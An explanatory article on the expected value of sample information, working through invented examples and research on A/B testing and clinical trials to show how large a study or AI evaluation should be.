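# Expected value of sample information: how large should a study or an AI evaluation be?

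## What a study is worth before it is run

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is how much the results of a planned study would improve a decision on average. An analyst can calculate it before anyone collects data. Subtracting the cost of the study gives the expected net gain of sampling (ENGS), which some authors call the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). A decision-maker who follows the method runs the study with the highest ENGS, or no study if every ENGS is negative.

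The method belongs to Bayesian decision theory, the branch of statistics that combines probabilities for unknown facts with values for the consequences of different actions. Two professors at Harvard Business School set it out for business problems around 1960. Health economists have since developed it furthest, using it to judge whether a new treatment needs another trial and how many patients that trial should enrol. AI developers and governments face the same question when they decide how many people to recruit for an expensive experiment or how many times to repeat a noisy test of a model.

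### The decision without a study

Take a choice between accepting an option and declining it. If circumstances are good, accepting gains 10. If they are bad, accepting loses 10. Declining gives 0 either way. The decision-maker puts the probability of good circumstances at 0.4. (These numbers are an invented illustration; the unit could be a thousand pounds or a million.)

The probabilities of 0.4 for good and 0.6 for bad are her prior, which is her probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the study. The unknown has only two possible values, so a single number determines the whole distribution. For a quantity such as the average effect of a drug, the prior would be a curve over many possible values.

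The gains and losses are measured as net benefit, which is the value of an option's consequences minus its costs, with both on the same scale. Health economists usually put them on the same scale by pricing health in money. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) write the net monetary benefit of a policy as λY − C, where Y is the health gained, C is the cost and λ is what the decision-maker will pay for one unit of health. At the time, NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the health service in England, used a λ of around £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by its quality. At £20,000, a treatment that adds 0.1 of such a year and costs £1,500 has a net benefit of 0.1 × £20,000 − £1,500 = £500.

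The scale used to measure value need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, describe the director of a clinic who must choose between an old drug and a new one. The director can measure the value of the choice by the number of patients cured, and most of the loss from further experiments by their effect on cures among participating patients. The method requires value to be proportional to the amount on the scale, so a gain of 20 must be worth exactly twice a gain of 10.

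In the illustration, the expected net benefit of accepting is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2,

and that of declining is 0. Declining is therefore the default action: the option that looks best on present information, and the one the decision-maker would take if no one ran a study. It may well be a mistake, since there is a 0.4 chance that she is passing up a gain of 10. But if she has to choose today, that chance is already in the sum, and declining still comes out ahead. Her uncertainty matters to a separate decision, which is whether to find out more first.

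### Perfect information

Suppose she could learn the truth before choosing. With probability 0.4 she would learn that circumstances are good, accept, and gain 10. With probability 0.6 she would learn that they are bad, decline, and get 0. Her expected gain would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, compared with 0 for the default action. The difference, 4, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding. No study can be worth more than that for this decision, so she can turn down one that costs 5, whatever its design.

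Write NB(a, θ) for the net benefit of action a when the truth is θ, and E for an average over the prior. Then

EVPI = E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)].

Both terms average over θ and choose the best action, but in opposite orders. In the left term the decision-maker learns θ before choosing an action, while in the right term she must choose one action without knowing θ.

EVPI always equals the expected opportunity loss of the default action. Raiffa and Schlaifer define an action's opportunity loss as the amount by which it falls short of the best action for the true state. Declining loses 10 if circumstances are good and 0 if they are bad, which averages 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same number as before.

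### One imperfect test

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives a positive result with probability 0.8 when circumstances are good, and a negative result with probability 0.8 when they are bad. Multiplying the probability of each result in given circumstances by the prior probability of those circumstances gives the probability of each combination of circumstances and result.

| | Circumstances good | Circumstances bad | Total |
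|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Negative result | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.56 |

Bayesian updating means dividing each entry by the total of its row. The probability of good circumstances is 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.727 after a positive result and 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.143 after a negative one. Statisticians call these revised figures posterior probabilities.

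After a positive result, accepting has an expected net benefit of 10 × (0.727 − 0.273), or 4.545 without rounding, so the decision-maker accepts. After a negative result accepting would average −7.14, so she declines and gets 0. Before the test she does not know which result will come, and she weights each by its probability:

0.44 × 4.545 + 0.56 × 0 = 2.0.

The default action gives 0, so the EVSI of one test is 2.0. In general, with z for the result of the study,

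EVSI = E over z of {maxₐ E[NB(a, θ) | z]} − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)].

Counting mistakes gives the same answer. If she declines without testing, she is wrong with probability 0.40. If she follows the test, she declines a good option with probability 0.08 and accepts a bad one with probability 0.12, so she is wrong with probability 0.20. She loses 10 for each mistake in this example, so testing reduces her expected loss from 4.0 to 2.0. The remaining 2.0 is EVPI minus EVSI.

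### Several tests, and what they cost

Now suppose she can buy more than one test, and each errs independently of the others. Repeating a test that makes the same error every time would add nothing. Each positive result multiplies the odds of good circumstances by four, and each negative result divides them by four. Her starting odds are 0.4 to 0.6, so she should accept whenever positive results outnumber negative ones.

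With two tests, that means accepting only if both are positive. This happens with probability 0.8² = 0.64 in good circumstances and 0.2² = 0.04 in bad ones, so

EVSI = 10 × (0.4 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.04) = 10 × (0.256 − 0.024) = 2.32.

With three tests she accepts on two or three positives. The probability of that is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 in good circumstances and 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104 in bad ones, and

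EVSI = 10 × (0.4 × 0.896 − 0.6 × 0.104) = 10 × (0.3584 − 0.0624) = 2.96.

The same sum gives the rest of the table. The last two columns subtract the cost of the tests, at 0.5 per test in the first and 0.2 in the second.

| Tests | Chance she accepts, if good | Chance she accepts, if bad | EVSI | ENGS at 0.5 a test | ENGS at 0.2 a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 2.00 | **1.50** | 1.80 |
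| 2 | 0.640 | 0.040 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 2.96 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 0.819 | 0.027 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 3.42 | 0.92 | **2.42** |
| 6 | 0.901 | 0.017 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 3.67 | 0.17 | 2.27 |

At 0.5 per test, the best number of tests is one, though running three is only 0.04 worse. At 0.2 per test, the best number is five.

The table can stop at seven tests because Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that it is never worth spending more on enlarging a study than the expected loss remaining at its current size. After five tests the remaining loss is 4 − 3.42 = 0.58, which covers at most two more tests at 0.2 each. At the higher price, the loss of 2.0 remaining after one test covers at most four more, so no study larger than five tests can be the best choice.

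These figures assume that she fixes the number of tests in advance. If each test costs 0.5, she can do a little better by buying a second test only if the first is positive. After a negative first test, a positive second would only return her probability to 0.4, where she declines anyway, so the second test could not change her decision. This plan has the same EVSI as two tests, 2.32, at an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.72, for a net gain of 1.60.

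The method also works when there are more than two possible truths. The online tutorial *Optimizing sample size the economic way* considers an action that costs $1,000 and has an uncertain payoff. The prior for the payoff is a bell curve centred on $0 with a standard deviation of $2,000. Each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of about $6,000, and measuring costs $150 to set up plus $2 per measurement. The sums over two states become integrals, which the tutorial approximates by simulation. It compares eight sample sizes from 5 to 200 and finds that 30 is the best, with a measurement cost of $210, an EVSI of about $298 and a net gain of about $88.

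### Information that cannot change the action

Once a result is in, we can calculate its value. With one test, a positive result is worth 4.545, because the decision-maker accepts where she would have declined. A negative result is worth 0, because although it gives her much better grounds for declining, she would have declined anyway. EVSI is the average of these values over all the results that might occur. If every possible result would leave the default action in place, the study has an EVSI of zero, however accurate it is.

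This can easily happen, for example if the prior probability of good circumstances is 0.1 instead of 0.4. A positive result then has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and it raises the probability of good circumstances to 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31. Accepting would still average −3.85, so she declines after either result and the test is worth nothing to her, although EVPI is 0.1 × 10 = 1. With these stakes, a single 80% test has value only if the prior is between 0.2 and 0.8. Two tests together have value even at a prior of 0.1, because two positives would raise the probability to 0.64 and lead her to accept. Their value is 10 × (0.1 × 0.64 − 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.28.

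A study's value depends on the decision it would inform. A study that is worthless for one decision may be valuable for another, or for someone with a different prior, so an analyst who ignores those other uses will undervalue it.

A study may not be worth running even if its result could change the action. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a component for an electronic system, which an engineer can adjust by hand at extra expense or install as it is. The probability that it needs adjusting is 0.3. The engineer can first use an expensive and fallible tester. A favourable reading (probability 0.55) makes it best to install the component unadjusted, with an expected utility of 85, and an unfavourable reading makes it best to adjust it, with an expected utility of 65. These figures include the cost of the test, and they average 0.55 × 85 + 0.45 × 65 = 76. Adjusting the component without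 testing has an expected utility of 82, so the engineer should not use the tester, even though its reading would determine the best action.

### Why EVSI cannot be negative

ENGS can be negative, as it is for that tester, but EVSI, which leaves out the study's cost, is never negative. The decision-maker can still take the default action after any result z, so the best action given z is at least as good, by her posterior probabilities, as the default. Posterior probabilities average back to the prior, so the expected net benefit of always taking the default action, averaged over all results, is the same as before the study. The informed decision therefore has an expected net benefit at least as high as the uninformed one, and strictly higher if some result with a positive probability makes another action better than the default.

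In the illustration, the posterior probabilities of 0.727 and 0.143, weighted by the 0.44 and 0.56 probabilities of a positive and a negative result, average 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40, which is the prior. Accepting regardless of the result would yield +2.0 from the positive results and −4.0 from the negative ones, for a total of −2, as before. The test creates value only because she can accept after a positive result and decline after a negative one, which avoids the −4.0.

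This theorem is older than the term EVSI. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published decades after his death, Ramsey proved that free information is worth having in expectation. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Philosophers usually cite the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 statement of the theorem. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to people who are uncertain of what they have observed.

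Schwarz says in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem is false unless certain conditions hold. The decision-maker must be free to ignore the data. If the prior is again 0.1 and a rule obliges her to accept after any positive result, the test has a value of 10 × (0.08 − 0.18) = −1.0, and she would be better off without it. The study must also leave the payoffs unchanged. A firm that has to publish its test results may lose customers because of the publication, whatever it then decides, and the proof does not cover that loss.

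She must also update correctly. Suppose the prior is 0.4 again, and a test she believes to be 80% accurate is no better than a coin toss. She will calculate an EVSI of 2.0. In reality, she will accept at random half the time, lose an average of 2 each time she accepts, and end up 1.0 worse off on average than if she had never tested. She calculates EVSI from her own probabilities, including those that describe how the study behaves, so errors in them carry over into the result.

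### Where the method comes from

Schlaifer (1959), in *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions*, presented the general approach to managers and business students. Savage (1972), whose *The Foundations of Statistics* supplied much of the philosophical case for Bayesian methods, wrote that Schlaifer's book had a great impact on practical statistics and that Schlaifer had developed his ideas wholly independently. In 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer published the mathematical treatment, and its fourth chapter defines EVPI, EVSI and ENGS as analysts still use them. They claimed no priority, writing in the preface that any particular formula in the book had more likely than not already appeared somewhere, and they left it to historians to assign credit.

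They also separated two tasks that statisticians had tended to treat as one. Terminal analysis is the choice of an action once the data are in. Preposterior analysis is the choice of a study before the data are known, and it requires the analyst to carry out a terminal analysis for every possible result and then average over them, as in the tables above. They complained that statisticians ordinarily paid lip service to consequences but settled decisions by a superstitious reliance on the figures 0.05 and 0.95.

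## How the value of a study grows with its size

The tests in the previous section had two possible results and informed a choice that depended on which of two possibilities was true. Most studies instead estimate a quantity that could take any value, such as the average effect of a drug or the profit from a new product. If the prior and the measurement errors are both normally distributed, EVSI has an exact formula, simple enough for a spreadsheet, that shows how the value of a study depends on the number of observations.

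### The normal case

Suppose a new option is worth θ and the old one is worth 0. The decision-maker's prior for θ is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. She can collect n independent observations, each equal to θ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. Their average, x̄, then has an error with standard deviation σ/√n.

After the study, her best estimate of θ is a weighted average of what she believed before and what she observed:

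posterior mean = (1 − w)·m + w·x̄, with w = n / (n + σ²/s²).

Her prior carries as much weight as σ²/s² observations, so the prior and the data get equal weight when n equals σ²/s².

She will choose the new option if the posterior mean is above zero, so the study matters only through its effect on that mean. Before she has the data, x̄ is itself uncertain. Its variance is s² + σ²/n, because both θ and the error can vary. Multiplying its standard deviation by w gives

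s_n = s·√(n / (n + σ²/s²)).

This is the preposterior standard deviation, which measures how far her best estimate is likely to move after she sees the data. It is zero when n = 0 and approaches s as n grows. Its square, s_n², is the part of the prior variance that the study removes on average.

Call the posterior mean M. Before the study, M is normal with mean m and standard deviation s_n. The decision-maker will get M in expectation if it is positive, and 0 otherwise, because she can keep the old option. Averaging over the positive values of M gives

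E[max(M, 0)] = m·Φ(m/s_n) + s_n·φ(m/s_n),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Without a study she gets the larger of m and 0. Subtracting that gives

EVSI = s_n·φ(m/s_n) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s_n),

whether m is positive or negative. Replacing s_n with s gives the EVPI. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, prove the same formula for A/B tests, the randomised experiments in which a company tries a change on some of its users before deciding whether to adopt it.

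Many studies compare a treatment group with a control group instead of observing θ directly. *Optimizing sample size the economic way* points out that with n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n. The formulas still hold if 2σ² replaces σ².

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company could replace a process at all its sites. The total gain is θ, in $ million, with m = −2, s = 4 and σ = 40. The company expects the new process to lose $2 million, so its default action is to keep the old one, but it sees a 31% chance that the new one is better. Each observation is a trial at one site, scaled up to the whole company, so it is very noisy. The prior carries as much information as 40²/4² = 100 observations.

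With n = 100, s_n = 4 × √(100/200) = 2.83 and m/s_n = −0.707. The normal curve has height 0.311 at that point and an area of 0.240 to its left, so

EVSI = 2.83 × 0.311 − 2 × 0.240 = 0.399,

or about $399,000. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The third column gives the average result that would be needed to make the new process look better than the old one, and the fourth gives the probability of such a result.

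| Observations | s_n | Average result needed | Chance of switching | EVSI ($ million) | Share of EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 20 | 5% | 0.024 | 3% |
| 25 | 1.79 | 8 | 13% | 0.118 | 15% |
| 50 | 2.31 | 4 | 19% | 0.247 | 31% |
| 100 | 2.83 | 2 | 24% | 0.399 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.27 | 1 | 27% | 0.540 | 68% |
| 400 | 3.58 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.645 | 81% |
| Perfect information | 4.00 | 0 | 31% | 0.791 | 100% |

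If the company had to compare 100 sites using the new process with 100 using the old one, and σ were the spread among sites in each group, the study would be worth only 0.247, the same as a study with 50 direct observations.

In large studies, extra data adds little. The gap between EVSI and EVPI is 0.065 at 1,000 observations and 0.034 at 2,000, so doubling the study cuts the gap by about half. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, prove that for a wide range of priors, the value of one more observation eventually falls in proportion to 1/n². By that stage, more data helps only when θ is close to zero, where the wrong choice loses very little.

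### Why the first observations are worth so little

A single observation is worth about two cents in this example. It would make the new process look better only if it exceeded 200, and the chance of that is roughly one in four million, because the observation has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of about 40. Five observations together are worth about $3,300, and ten are worth $24,000.

The value of the next observation therefore rises before it falls. Azevedo, Mao and their co-authors give a formula for the turning point. With r = m/s, it is

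n̂ = (σ²/8s²)·(r² − 1 + √(r⁴ + 14r² + 1)),

which is about 17 here. At that size, one more observation is worth about $6,500. The figure drops to $2,200 at 100 observations and $300 at 400. A company that cut a planned study from 50 observations to 10 would save four-fifths of the observations but lose nine-tenths of the value.

Economists call this pattern the Radner–Stiglitz nonconcavity, after a theorem that Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If larger amounts are valuable, the marginal value must therefore rise over some range. As a result, people will not buy small quantities of information, and their demand can jump as its price falls (Chade and Schlee 2001, *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*).

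*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why a small study can have almost no value. When there are only a few actions to choose from, each one is best over a range of beliefs. If someone's beliefs are well inside one of those ranges, a study that barely moves them cannot change her action. Normally distributed data can produce a result of any size, so the value in the company's example is never exactly zero, but for small studies it is close enough to zero to make no practical difference.

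The flat start disappears when m = 0, because the company is indifferent between the two processes and any result that raises its estimate above zero is a reason to adopt the new one. The second term of the formula drops out, leaving EVSI = 0.399·s_n. For small n, s_n grows with the square root of n, so EVSI rises most steeply at the start. With s and σ unchanged, the first observation is worth about $159,000 and the first ten together are worth $481,000.

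Exact indifference is rare, but being close to it has almost the same effect. With m = −0.2, the turning point is at a quarter of one observation, so every study is past it, and the first observation is worth $78,000. With m = −8, the turning point is at 144 observations. Even perfect information is then worth only $34,000, because the new process is very unlikely to be better.

One condition of Radner and Stiglitz's theorem is that the probabilities of different results change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. Chade and Schlee point out that this fails when the amount is the number of normal observations, because the first few separate the possible truths too quickly. The flat start in the company's example therefore needs its own proof, which Azevedo and colleagues supply for a normal prior with m ≠ 0. Chade and Schlee also construct a decision with normal observations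 in which each additional observation is worth more than the last, however many there are. Their example requires a payoff with no upper limit.

Whitmeyer measures the amount of information in a study by how far it moves beliefs on average, and assumes that the decision-maker picks the most useful study for each amount. He finds that the value then has no flat start. It has diminishing returns from the beginning, because the decision-maker can always choose a study that usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals a great deal. For example, a 1% chance of learning θ exactly would be worth 1% of the EVPI to the company, or $7,900. So the flat start arises when getting more information means repeating the same noisy observation. If the company could run one trial with an error of 4 instead of 40, that trial would be worth as much as 100 of the noisy ones.

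The flat start also depends on having a discrete choice to make. Some studies exist to produce an estimate, such as the number of people with a disease, and a natural measure of loss is then the squared error. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to HIV prevalence in London and shows that EVSI is then the expected fall in variance. In the normal case that is s_n², and the first observation increases it the most. An agency that values accuracy for its own sake could reasonably pay for a small survey that would be useless to someone with a firm default action.

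### Yes/no outcomes

In many studies each observation is a success or a failure, and the probability of success, p, is unknown. The most convenient prior for p is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β). Its mean is α/(α + β), and it works as if the decision-maker had already seen α successes and β failures. After x successes in n trials, her estimate of p becomes (α + x)/(α + β + n).

To find the value of the study, she also needs the probability of each possible x before the trials. Averaging over her prior gives the beta-binomial distribution:

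P(x) = C(n, x)·B(α + x, β + n − x) / B(α, β).

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to arrange x successes among n trials, and B is the beta function, which spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate. Suppose that the new option is worth K·(p − c), so that c is the success rate at which it breaks even, and that the old option is worth 0. Then

EVSI = K·{Σ P(x)·max[(α + x)/(α + β + n) − c, 0] − max[α/(α + β) − c, 0]},

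where the sum runs over every x from 0 to n.

In another invented example, suppose a training course is worth $10 million times the amount by which its pass rate exceeds 0.5. The prior is Beta(1, 3), so the expected pass rate is 0.25 and the default action is not to run the course. If one trainee tries it and passes, the estimate rises to 2/5, which is still too low. If two try it and both pass, the estimate rises to 3/6, which is the break-even rate. A study with one or two trainees is therefore worth nothing.

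With three trainees, there is a 5% chance that all of them pass. The estimate would then be 4/7, or 0.071 above break-even, so the study is worth 10 × 0.05 × 0.071 = 0.036, or about $36,000. A fourth trainee adds no value, because three passes out of four would put the estimate at 0.5, which is the break-even point. The value can rise in steps like this whenever the results are counts.

| Trainees | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Perfect information |
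|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVSI ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.087 | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.156 |

The preposterior standard deviation has the same form as before, with α + β in place of σ²/s², so this prior carries as much weight as four observations. With ten trainees, putting that standard deviation into the normal formula instead of computing the sum gives 0.045, about half the correct value of 0.087. The result is too low because Beta(1, 3) gives more probability to very high pass rates than a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation, and much of the study's value comes from those high rates.

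### Rare large effects

The shape of the prior can matter far more than this. Suppose that θ, the value of the company's new process, has a one in a thousand chance of being 124.4 and is otherwise −2.13. The prior mean and standard deviation are still m = −2 and s = 4, and σ is still 40, but the first observation is now worth about $80,000 instead of two cents. A single result above 97 is enough to justify adopting the process, and the chance of one is 75% if the process is the rare success and 0.7% if it is not. Ten observations are worth practically the full EVPI of $124,000.

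Suppose the company has ten such options, unrelated to one another, and 100 observations to divide among them. With the two-value prior, testing all ten options with ten observations each yields a total value of 1.24, compared with 0.124 for using all 100 on one option. With the normal prior, testing all ten yields 0.24 and testing one yields 0.40. The best plan with that prior is to test three options with about a third of the observations each, which yields a total of 0.50.

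Azevedo, Deng and their co-authors worked out when each strategy is better for A/B tests. In their model, a company divides a fixed number of users among a set of ideas. The prior can have fat tails, meaning that the probability of an effect larger than x falls only as a power of x, roughly as x^(−k). Very large effects are more common when the tail exponent k is smaller. For ideas that lose money on average, they find that the better strategy depends on whether k is above 3, where the first users in a test have zero marginal value, or below 3, where their marginal value is infinite.

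They explain the number 3 with a rough calculation. If the company adopts an idea only when its measured effect is more than five standard errors above zero (a standard error is σ/√n, the typical error in the average), it will adopt nearly all ideas with a true effect above seven standard errors. The value of those ideas is the sum of each effect size times its probability, over all effects beyond 7σ/√n. This sum is proportional to n^((k−1)/2). The exponent is below 1 when k is below 3, so returns diminish from the start, and above 1 when k is above 3, so returns increase at first.

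With thin tails and few users, the company should therefore test only some of its ideas. With fat tails, it should test every idea, and if users are scarce enough, it should assign the same number of users to each.

Azevedo and colleagues studied about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to see which case applied in practice. The average experiment had around 20 million users. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, and most changes barely affected it. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the largest was 1.5%. Staff considered a 1% improvement worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

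The draft of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* fits a prior to these results and estimates a tail exponent of 1.15 for the main measure, far below 3. It calculates that running 20% more experiments, with fewer users in each, would increase the expected gains by about 18%. The published version (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same general conclusion but drops the draft's claim that simple changes could "dramatically" increase productivity.

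This result calls for caution, partly because a few technical faults in an experiment can look like a few huge successes. The authors removed every experiment that showed signs of a fault, but they could not be sure of catching them all. They also removed experiments with fewer than a million users, so their conclusions about small tests rely on the fitted model. The result also depends on what the company measures. For two measures of long-run use, which Bing's engineers considered more important, the estimated exponents were about 4 and 3.8, which are above the dividing line and favour a few large tests. The authors warn against applying the Bing estimates to newer products or to settings such as anti-poverty programmes.

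Whether a small study is worth running depends on how much of the possible gain comes from effects so large that even a crude study would reveal them. A normal prior implies that almost none of it does, so an analyst who uses one for convenience is making a strong assumption about the value of small studies.

### The limit set by bias

So far, each observation has had its own independent error, and averaging enough observations removes nearly all of this error. Many studies also have a bias, an error that all observations share, and collecting more observations of the same kind does not reduce it. For example, the sites that volunteer for a trial may be better managed than the rest, or the trial may be too short to show the long-term effect.

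If the decision-maker knew the size of the bias, she could subtract it. Suppose instead that she only knows that it could go either way, and describes it by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation b. The variance of the error in x̄ is now b² + σ²/n, and the preposterior standard deviation becomes

s_n = s² / √(s² + b² + σ²/n).

As n grows, the last term goes to zero and s_n tends to s²/√(s² + b²), which is less than s. The formula for EVSI is otherwise the same. The next table shows EVSI in $ million for the company's original example, without bias and with b = 4.

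| Observations | EVSI, no bias | EVSI, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.247 |
| 400 | 0.645 | 0.350 |
| No limit | 0.791 | 0.399 |

A study with this sort of bias can never be worth more than σ²/b² unbiased observations, however large it is. With b = 4, the limit is 100 observations, worth 0.399, or half of the EVPI. With b = 1, it is 1,600 observations, worth 0.749, and the bias hardly matters. With b = 8, it is 25 observations, worth 0.118.

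Leaving the bias out of the calculation causes two errors. First, an analyst who assumes b = 0 will value a study of 400 observations at 0.645, when it is worth at most 0.350. Second, the company will trust the results too much and adopt the new process whenever the average result exceeds 0.5, although with b = 4 the threshold should be 2.5. Using the wrong threshold reduces the study's actual value to 0.298, less than half the analyst's estimate.

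Once a study is close to its ceiling, the company would do better to find a source of evidence with a different bias than to enlarge the study. Two very large studies with independent biases, each with b = 4, are together worth 0.540, which is more than either could be worth alone at any size.

In small studies, by contrast, noise matters much more than bias. At ten observations, removing the bias would add only about $5,000 to the value. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, find a similar pattern in pilot trials, where the bias comes from recruiting people who differ from the population that would get the treatment. In their model, the treatment moves on to a larger trial only if the pilot gives a statistically significant result. With a large budget, the best pilot recruits a representative sample, because any other sample, however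 large, will give the wrong answer for some treatments. With a very small budget, the best pilot recruits from a single group, chosen for its low recruitment cost, its large expected effect and how well it predicts the effect in everyone else. The small-budget result applies only where a significance test decides whether the treatment moves on, and Li and colleagues do not defend such tests as the right way to make that decision.

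## Choosing the size with the greatest net gain

More data never lowers EVSI, so EVSI alone gives no reason to stop collecting. But collecting data costs money and often makes people wait for a better option, and ENGS accounts for both.

### From one person to everyone affected

Health economists usually calculate EVSI for one patient and then multiply it by the number of patients whose treatment depends on the decision. Write N for that number, F for the fixed cost of the study, c for the cost of each participant and D(n) for what people lose because of the study itself, mainly by waiting for its results. Then

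ENGS(n) = N·EVSI(n) − F − c·n − D(n).

N covers future patients as well as present ones. If I people face the choice each year, the decision stays relevant for T years, and the analyst discounts later benefits at a rate r per year, then

N = I/(1 + r) + I/(1 + r)² + … + I/(1 + r)^T.

In an invented example with 50,000 patients a year for 10 years and a discount rate of 3.5%, N is about 416,000 rather than the undiscounted 500,000. A study with an EVSI of £10 per patient is therefore worth £4.16 million before costs. If the study takes three years, doctors will treat the first three years' patients without its results. That reduces N to 276,000 and the value to £2.76 million.

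T is usually the hardest of these inputs to justify. The period it represents ends when something makes the comparison obsolete, such as a better drug or, for a test of an AI model, the model's successor.

The formula also assumes that everyone acts on the result. If half of all doctors ignored the result, whatever it was, the study would be worth half as much. In practice, uptake may depend on how strong the evidence is, so a trial can also add value by persuading people to use a treatment that already looked better. *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation* relaxes the assumption of full uptake for two recent trials and reports a "profound effect" on the best sample size and the net gain.

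*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* (Heath, Hunink and colleagues, 2021) counts two losses besides the research budget. Patients outside the trial may get a beneficial treatment later than they could have, and some participants receive the worse of the treatments being compared. If N already excludes the waiting years, subtracting the loss from delay in D(n) would count it twice.

### The best size in the company's example

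The company in the previous section was deciding whether to replace a process at all its sites. It expected the new process to lose $2 million, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and each observation had an error of $40 million. Those figures cover the whole company, so N is 1. Suppose that a study costs $100,000 to set up (F = 0.1, in $ million) and $1,000 per observation (c = 0.001), and that waiting costs nothing.

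| Observations | EVSI | Cost | ENGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.110 | −0.086 |
| 25 | 0.118 | 0.125 | −0.007 |
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.150 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| **186** | **0.527** | **0.286** | **0.241** |
| 300 | 0.606 | 0.400 | 0.206 |
| 400 | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.145 |

The best size is about 186 observations, with a net gain of $241,000. A study with fewer than 27 observations or more than about 585 would lose the company money.

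At the best size, the last observation is worth what it costs. In the normal case, the value of one more observation is approximately

φ(m/s_n) · s·n₀ / (2·√n·(n + n₀)^(3/2)),

where n₀ = σ²/s² is the number of observations to which the prior is equivalent, here 100. At n = 186 this comes to 0.001, or $1,000. A smaller study would leave out observations worth more than $1,000 each, and a larger one would include observations worth less.

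This rule needs care because the value of an extra observation rises before it falls. The fourth observation is also worth about $1,000, but the fifth is worth more, so stopping at four would be close to the company's worst choice. An analyst should therefore calculate ENGS over the whole range of sizes instead of adding observations one at a time until the next one looks too expensive.

The fixed cost does not appear in the rule, so it does not affect the best size. Raising it from $100,000 to $300,000 would lower every ENGS in the table by $200,000 and leave 186 as the best size. But the fixed cost does affect whether to run a study at all. At about $341,000 the best study would only break even, and above that the company should not run one. Money already spent on setup is irrelevant to both decisions.

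Every size from 140 to 240 gives a net gain within about $10,000 of the highest, so the company does not need exactly 186 observations. Mistakes in the prior or the estimated stakes are likely to matter more than adding or dropping a few dozen observations.

### What waiting costs

Now suppose the company can observe only 100 sites a year, and the new process would be useful for ten years, with the same gain each year. A study of n observations delays the decision by n/100 years, so the study loses a fraction n/1000 of its value. The best size falls from 186 to about 127, and the net gain falls from $241,000 to about $167,000. Each extra observation now costs more than its $1,000 fee because it also delays the gain from the rest of the study.

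Waiting costs more when the default action is to adopt. If the company expected the new process to gain $2 million instead of losing $2 million, the EVSI for each study size would not change. But if it had to keep the old process everywhere until the results came in, it would also give up an expected $200,000 for each year of delay. Even the best study size, about 63 observations, would then lose $11,000, so the company should adopt the new process at once, without a study.

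In real trials, the loss from delay can exceed the financial cost of the research. In *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* (2018), Homer, Shen and colleagues valued a trial of a bladder test that some surgeons use before operating on women with incontinence. They started from a pilot trial with usable data on 218 women. They put the EVSI at £30 million, the financial cost at £1.8 million and the loss from delay at £8.9 million, which left a net gain of about £19 million. The net gain was greatest with 91 women per group. They raised the total to 404 because only about half the women in the pilot had completed the quality-of-life questionnaires.

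When Homer and colleagues measured quality of life with a different questionnaire, the preferred option changed from testing to not testing and the EVSI doubled to £61 million, but the best sample size rose only to 103 per group.

### Why the best size grows with the square root of the population

The best size also grows slowly with the number of people affected. A large study can lead to a wrong decision only if the true effect is within about one standard error (σ/√n) of zero, and the probability of that is proportional to 1/√n. The loss from a wrong decision is then about the size of the standard error, so it is also proportional to 1/√n. The expected loss is the product of the two, so it is proportional to 1/n.

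For the normal case the remaining loss is about A/n, where

A = σ²·φ(m/s) / (2s).

In the company's example A is 70.4. The formula predicts a remaining loss of 0.070 after 1,000 observations, and the exact figure is 0.065.

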